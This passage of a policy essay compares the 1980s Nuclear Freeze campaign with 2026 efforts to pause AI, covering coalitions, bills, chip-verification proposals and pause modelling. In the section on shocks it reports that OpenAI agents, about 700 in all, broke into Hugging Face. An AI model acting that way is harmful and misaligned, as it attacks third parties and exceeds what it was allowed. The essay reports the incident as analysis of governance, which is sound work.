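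*Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), the organizers' notice for a workshop at MIT, says the walkout would demand a pause in AI development "until a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". The notice does not say who would judge whether a plan was good enough, or whether companies would have to stop training new models, releasing them, or both. Forsberg's Call was much more exact about which activities and weapons it covered. Students elsewhere in Boston also planned to call for a "national freeze", according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). A national freeze is unilateral, and Forsberg had asked the peace movement to give up unilateral demands.

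On its campaign page, under the heading "1982", Irreplaceable writes that experts dismissed the idea of a freeze as naive and that a million people came to Central Park, after which "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The photograph shows marchers with banners about freezing the arms race, but it was taken at an anniversary march in 2022, according to its caption.

The wording implies that the rally caused the two governments to back down. But world stockpiles grew for another four years, and historians who credit the movement with influence describe a slower process. The page adds, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn", but the protest on 12 June 1982 was a Saturday march and rally, not a walkout. A reader who knew only this panel would think that one very large protest had been enough, and would not learn about the two years of petitions and town meetings before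 it.

Another part of the page, headed "In their own words…", draws less on the Freeze. It quotes people who build AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, says "we need to slow down". Retired admirals and scientists supported the Freeze, but it could not quote the companies building missiles saying that their products might kill everyone. The page also quotes Amodei, which is somewhat awkward for the campaign because he wants companies to pace their own progress, while the progressive lawmakers whom Conley cites want Congress and regulators to take the lead.

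Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* runs from 2026 to 2030, about as long as the plan Forsberg drew up with Sommaripa:

| Stage | Forsberg's plan, 1980–84 | Irreplaceable's plan, 2026–30 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Win over the peace organizations | Turn anger over data centres, electric bills, layoffs and children's use of AI into a mass base |
| Second | Seek the backing of major interest groups | Bring labour, consumer, child safety, climate and faith groups together to write a shared federal agenda |
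| Third | Educate "Middle America" | Press every politician in the 2028 elections to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown" |
| Fourth | Carry the issue into elections | Push a new president and Congress to legislate in their first hundred days |
| Result | A bilateral freeze, as a first step toward reductions | Binding regulations by 1 January 2030 |

Forsberg wrote a demand first and then looked for supporters. Irreplaceable planned to gather supporters first and let the coalition settle its agenda in 2027, but it was already calling for a freeze by October 2026. The slogan also fits badly with the timetable, because the campaign calls for a freeze "now" but expects binding rules more than three years later.

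The comparison soon drew criticism. At the end of November, the news site Semafor reported on a new campaign by a group that wants to freeze AI development. Rothman (2026) replied the next day in National Review, in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, that AI's most uncompromising opponents had "settled on a historical model". His claim doesn't quite fit Stop AI, which is about as uncompromising as any of these groups but wants a permanent ban.

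### What the AI campaigns share with the Freeze

Irreplaceable has one slogan but many grievances, whereas Forsberg had cut her own programme down to one demand. The group writes on its page that people will not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. Before the walkout, WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety among the speakers' concerns.

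A longer list of grievances could attract more supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the AI safety field may need a broader base to get what it wants, and many people who have never thought about superintelligence worry about their jobs. Harrison found that opponents of genetically modified crops in Europe had talked more about injustice than about risk, and had won a de facto moratorium. Even the Central Park marchers' slogan included a second demand, "Fund Human Needs". But a freeze would not address every grievance. It would leave existing AI systems in use and existing data centres running, so people angry about either would have reason to want something else.

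The later version of Irreplaceable's page lists 22 partner organizations, including the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, Public Citizen and National Nurses United. Most are progressive. None is a church body, which is a serious gap if Lovely is right that religious groups mattered most to the Freeze.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, has a wider coalition behind it. Its signatories include the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Progressive Democrats of America and PauseAI. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that in July Nobel laureates met scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican, urged governments to halt both the nuclear and the AI arms races, and called on the public to mobilize.

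It may be hard to turn that agreement into support for a joint halt. Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger limits on AI, published an "America First AI Policy" in October. The group proposes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026), which the United States could impose without any agreement with China. In the 1980s, Freeze supporters from different parties could at least endorse the same short text.

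Opponents of AI have come closest to matching the Freeze's record in local votes. In November 2026, voters rejected new data centres in 46 of 47 local referendums across about thirteen states, according to *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (Huq, 2026). That is a better winning rate than the Freeze had in 1982. But each vote was about building data centres, and Huq attributes the opposition to worries about water, the electricity grid and noise. A voter could reject a data centre for those reasons without wanting AI development to stop. Voters on the 1982 freeze measures all answered much the same national question, so the results could be added together.

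The street protests have been small. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026. Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reports that about two dozen protested outside the technology conference in September. The October walkout reached 50 cities and college campuses, but KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) also reports a crowd of about two dozen outside OpenAI's office, in the city where many people who build AI live. It is too early to compare these numbers with Central Park, because Irreplaceable was two months old, whereas the 1982 rally came more than two years after the Call.

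The kind of place where organizers campaign matters, as well as the number of places. Nineteen of the 22 walkout sites that Irreplaceable listed beforehand were colleges. Freeze organizers, by contrast, went to town meetings, where they had to persuade neighbours who had come to discuss the roads and the school budget.

The AI campaign is further along in Congress than the Freeze was at the same age. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in early September 2026, weeks before the walkout. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason magazine, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The Kennedy-Hatfield resolution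 of 1982 had a Republican sponsor and was nonbinding. Some House members backed the freeze and then the MX missile. The Sanders-Casar bill would have legal force, so members who voted for it could not easily go on to support the work it forbids.

By November, Casar had already begun to talk about a smaller measure, calling a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. A narrower ban might pass more easily, but it would be the kind of partial limit that Forsberg thought was too easy to get around.

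## Does the comparison hold for AI?

Rothman thinks the Freeze is a poor model for AI campaigners, even though they can borrow its slogans and methods. His National Review article repeats Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Rothman's case depends on whether the Freeze helped to end the arms race, not on whether it won its demand or changed American policy. Krauthammer objected that a freeze would have given up the leverage needed for real cuts. If he was right, Reagan's build-up ended the arms race and the marchers were wrong to oppose it.

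The INF Treaty gives this argument some support, though Gorbachev's arrival explains the timing better. Either way, the argument applies poorly to AI. Reagan could build Pershing II missiles and later trade them away. The AI campaigners believe that building superintelligence is itself the danger, so a government could not safely build it first and bargain afterwards. Krauthammer's advice to keep something to trade still makes sense for less dangerous assets, such as access to advanced chips.

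Another conservative critic, Watson (2026), attacks a different nuclear precedent in *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Responding to calls for an AI version of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, he objects that the bomb spread anyway, beyond the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. Nine countries have it now. That is a better record than he suggests, since President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and three of the four extra countries never signed the treaty. Although that record may be good enough for nuclear weapons, a superintelligence treaty with four exceptions may be useless if a single developer could do irreversible harm.

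*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that use nuclear history to draw lessons about AI. Critics of such studies point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, and that it is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it helps to know why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good reason to study the Freeze, though it is less help to someone who wants to repeat it.

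### Companies and customers

The American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear weapons, so an agreement between them could have stopped the buildup. But companies own frontier AI and make money from it. Lovely, who wants campaigners to copy the Freeze, admits the commercial scale is new. ChatGPT gained users faster than any earlier consumer software, and Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that of any other company its size.

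One reader of Harrison's study of AI protest objected that AI is more like the railroads than the technologies Harrison examined. The reader wrote that AI companies could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and that policymakers see AI as unusually important to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that protesters had beaten rich industries before. German energy companies stood to gain around €73 billion from a 2010 law that extended the lives of nuclear plants, but Germany reversed the policy in 2011. However, the reversal came just after the Fukushima disaster, which helped the protesters in a way that AI campaigners cannot plan for. Harrison accepted that AI is more strategically important than his other cases.

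Missile builders also lobbied for their contracts, but AI, unlike missiles, is a product that voters use at work. A pause on new models would leave today's products available, so ordinary users would lose only the improvements. Investors who paid for data centres expecting much better models would lose far more, and they have the money to fight a pause.

Private ownership also gives the campaign some unusual allies. Watson reports that in July 2026 thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking Washington to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. By September the heads of major AI companies were calling for a "pause", according to *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement by the digital rights group Fight for the Future. A company that is ahead might well welcome a pause that keeps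 its competitors from catching up.

### Who is ahead?

Forsberg could argue that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so stopping together would leave neither side behind. In AI, the United States leads China by some months. If it paused alone, it would give up that lead, and if both paused, China would have to accept second place while the agreement lasted. Hatz describes a similar problem with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

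The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower. In the model the follower's monthly progress is the sum of two parts:

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader's work. Gan sets δ at about 0.106, so diffusion closes roughly a tenth of the gap each month. A follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its early progress from diffusion. A leader that pauses has more time than the size of its lead suggests, because the follower has less and less to copy as it catches up. Closing a six-month gap then takes 12 months.

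But the model also implies that parity makes an AI pause harder to enforce, the opposite of Forsberg's argument about a nuclear freeze. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Parity made a nuclear freeze safer because a few hidden missiles could not disarm an opponent with thousands. Between two nearly equal AI powers, a small secret advance could put one ahead, and its lead might then grow if its AI speeds up research.

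Gan's inputs are assumptions, many of them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the exact months deserve little weight. The general result is more believable, and Hatz describes earlier work that also found closely matched competitors especially dangerous.

### What would a pause leave running?

Under a nuclear freeze, each country would have kept enough weapons to deter an attack, even if the other cheated a little. Existing AI models offer no comparable protection against a rival that secretly builds a better one. A pause would also let much of the AI industry keep operating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let countries keep making and using AI chips under monitoring so that people could still benefit from them.

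This gives up one of the strengths Forsberg saw in a complete freeze, the ban on production. If chip production continues, a country that decides to cheat has more computing power every month. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.74 months after two years, and the leader has that much less time to respond.

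In Gan's main example, an agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs once the response time drops below 6.89 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until almost month 32, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, much longer than either period. Stopping chip production would slow the decline in response time. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would go partway by banning both the construction of additional AI computing capacity in the United States and related exports, but it would not bind China's chipmakers.

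Research ideas are harder to control than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training more efficient, are often small pieces of knowledge that are difficult to secure. A researcher can carry one to a new job without writing anything down. Forsberg expected a test ban to hold back weapons designers. AI researchers also need to run tests, but they can try many ideas on a few chips.

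The nuclear freeze would not have stopped research completely either, and the House protected weapons research in its 1983 amendments. But a better bomb design is of little use until someone builds the bomb, whereas a better AI training method works on chips a country already has.

### What can each side see?

The Freeze called for a verifiable halt, and by the 1980s each superpower could watch the other's missile bases by satellite. Verifying a ban on underground tests was more contentious. American opponents of a test ban claimed that Soviet engineers could muffle an explosion by a factor of 300 by detonating it in a huge, deep cavern. The Soviet government distrusted American demands for on-site inspections.

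In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall how scientists worked around this dispute. Cochran worked for an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, he suggested that his group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly set up seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, got approval over a weekend. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began installing three stations around the Semipalatinsk site. That month, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site.

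The seismologists chose instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because explosions are easier to pick out at those frequencies. In a 1979 recording from Norway, a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan, about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, stands out clearly at high frequencies, while a distant earthquake dominates the lower ones.

In August 1986 the House voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and his co-authors credit Soviet openness with a "dramatic impact" in the House. They took part in the events and have a stake in how they are told, but the timing is consistent with their claim. Supporters needed another six years to win enough votes in the Senate.

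Nuclear verification also had large gaps. The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy missiles but let them keep the warheads, because officials thought checking warhead destruction would be too intrusive. In 1989 Soviet physicists showed that a detector on a helicopter could pick up neutrons from a warhead on a ship 70 metres away. American scientists also worked out how to estimate a reactor's past plutonium production from its graphite, but no arms control agreement has used the method. Forsberg's freeze would have covered warhead production, and her claim that a complete halt would be easier to verify than a partial one was never properly tested.

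*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, and that no similar measurements exist for detecting harmful AI outcomes in advance. That is a serious problem for an agreement about how AI systems behave, but a pause agreement would mostly need to monitor chips and data centres, which are physical objects, though less conspicuous than missiles. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, while chips emit no comparable signal. It also cites another researcher, Baker, who is more hopeful and thinks that with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than verifying nuclear ones was.

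*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could police the data centres they know about. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to check the owner's description of it. As a last resort, they could cut the power. Newly made chips would also be fairly easy to track, because their production depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory.

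Chips that someone has already hidden are hard to find. Epoch AI, a research group, used public records and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It was looking only for large sites, and it traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, so a determined government could find many more. But satellite images reliably reveal only data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The draft treaty would monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. A secret data centre could be hundreds of times over that threshold and still be too small for satellites to find reliably.

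For this reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of searching for rogue data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests using suppliers' records and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. It concedes that well-concealed sites would be hard to find, and that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters.

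An underground nuclear explosion can be detected thousands of kilometres away, whether or not the country responsible cooperates. A training run gives no comparable signal, so inspectors verifying an AI pause would need access to chip factories and data centres from the beginning. Such access depends on a government's consent, and the Soviet Union allowed foreign seismologists near its test site only after Gorbachev came to power.

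### Is there enough time?

Suppose the AI campaign began in September 2026, the month in which Lovely proposed the Freeze as a model and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. If it then moved at the Freeze's pace, it would reach the same points on these dates:

| Event | Months after the Call of April 1980 | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central Park rally | 26 | November 2028 |
| House freeze resolution | 37 | October 2029 |
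| INF Treaty | 92 | May 2034 |
| START I | 135 | December 2037 |
| Last American nuclear test | 149 | February 2039 |

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. If he is right, an AI pause campaign that moved at the Freeze's pace would win a nonbinding resolution just before 2030 and its first treaty four years after that date.

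Ege Erdil, who took part in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), expects a longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. That would leave time for the equivalents of both treaties. But he gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. That would be earlier than the equivalent of the House vote.

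Delay also did less damage to the Freeze's cause than it could do to an AI pause. Both countries built thousands of warheads while the campaign was losing votes, but later agreements removed many of them. AI campaigners want to prevent something they think nobody could undo. According to the draft superintelligence treaty, monitoring also becomes harder the further AI advances before an agreement takes effect.

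An AI pause movement would not necessarily take as long as the Freeze did, however. For much of those 92 months, the Soviet Union had no leader who could make a deal with Reagan. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests five months after taking office, and in 1991 he responded to George H. W. Bush's cuts in short-range weapons in little more than a week. The starting date for the comparison is also debatable. Counting from PauseAI's founding in 2023 would put the equivalent of the INF Treaty in late 2030 or 2031, still slightly too late for Patel's forecast.

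### Does AI need a Hiroshima?

Governments sometimes move faster after a shock. Hatz recounts that between 1944 and 1951 they seriously considered plans for international control of atomic energy that would normally have seemed naive, but failed to agree on one.

The nearest thing to a shock in AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and in November California sued the company. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, concluded from that summer's reports about AI that we should be afraid and regulate aggressively. Even Watson, who opposes a pause, says AI's implications for cybersecurity persuaded Donald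 Trump to give up his hands-off approach and limit the release of some models.

These reactions came mostly from officials and commentators. In October only about two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's office. Doctors in the 1980s could tell audiences what a bomb would do to their own town, but a break-in at a software platform is much harder to picture.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, questions whether campaigners should be looking for a single AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. It compares AI to nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war, rather than to the explosions. It warns that treating AI as a sudden catastrophe encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. If AI does its damage gradually, there may never be a single event that sets off mass protests.

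The Freeze began 35 years after Hiroshima, so it didn't depend on a recent nuclear attack. In *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented*, Capelouto (2026) searched newspaper archives and found parallels between the old debate about nuclear power and the current one about AI, but also limits to the comparison. The important difference may be that people in 1980 already knew what nuclear weapons could do, while many people still doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe.

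### Could the campaign backfire?

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who wanted to slow AI have only accelerated it and are likely to do so again. There is some evidence for this. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the dangers of AI as a reason for building it themselves. Ellsberg complained similarly that the Freeze's main effect was Star Wars.

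A reader on LessWrong fairly objected that *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* treats everyone worried about AI as a single movement. People who started AI companies and people who want to ban superintelligence share a fear but responded in opposite ways. The paper's charge is more troubling as a warning about the campaign's message. If activists tell governments that superintelligence will be enormously powerful, some officials will conclude that their country must get it first. Telling them that nobody could control it gives them less reason to race. Sanders took the second approach in April 2026, when he brought American and Chinese experts to the Capitol and called for progress toward a treaty, as Common Dreams reports.

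A pause by one country could also make the world less safe. In Gan's model, when only the leader slows down and the follower keeps racing, two of the rules tested reduce the danger from the leader's own AI but raise the total danger. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. This is a strong argument against the "national freeze" that some Boston students demanded, but a much weaker one against PauseAI's proposed treaty.

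Even a joint pause could have a drawback, because chips would pile up while it lasted and development could then restart very quickly. Gan's model includes the extra chips, but it also assumes that safety research continues. In the model, a year of that research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. However, the modeled danger of training new systems depends on how much more capable they become, not on how quickly. If companies and regulators need time to adjust to each new system, a sudden restart would be riskier than the model implies.
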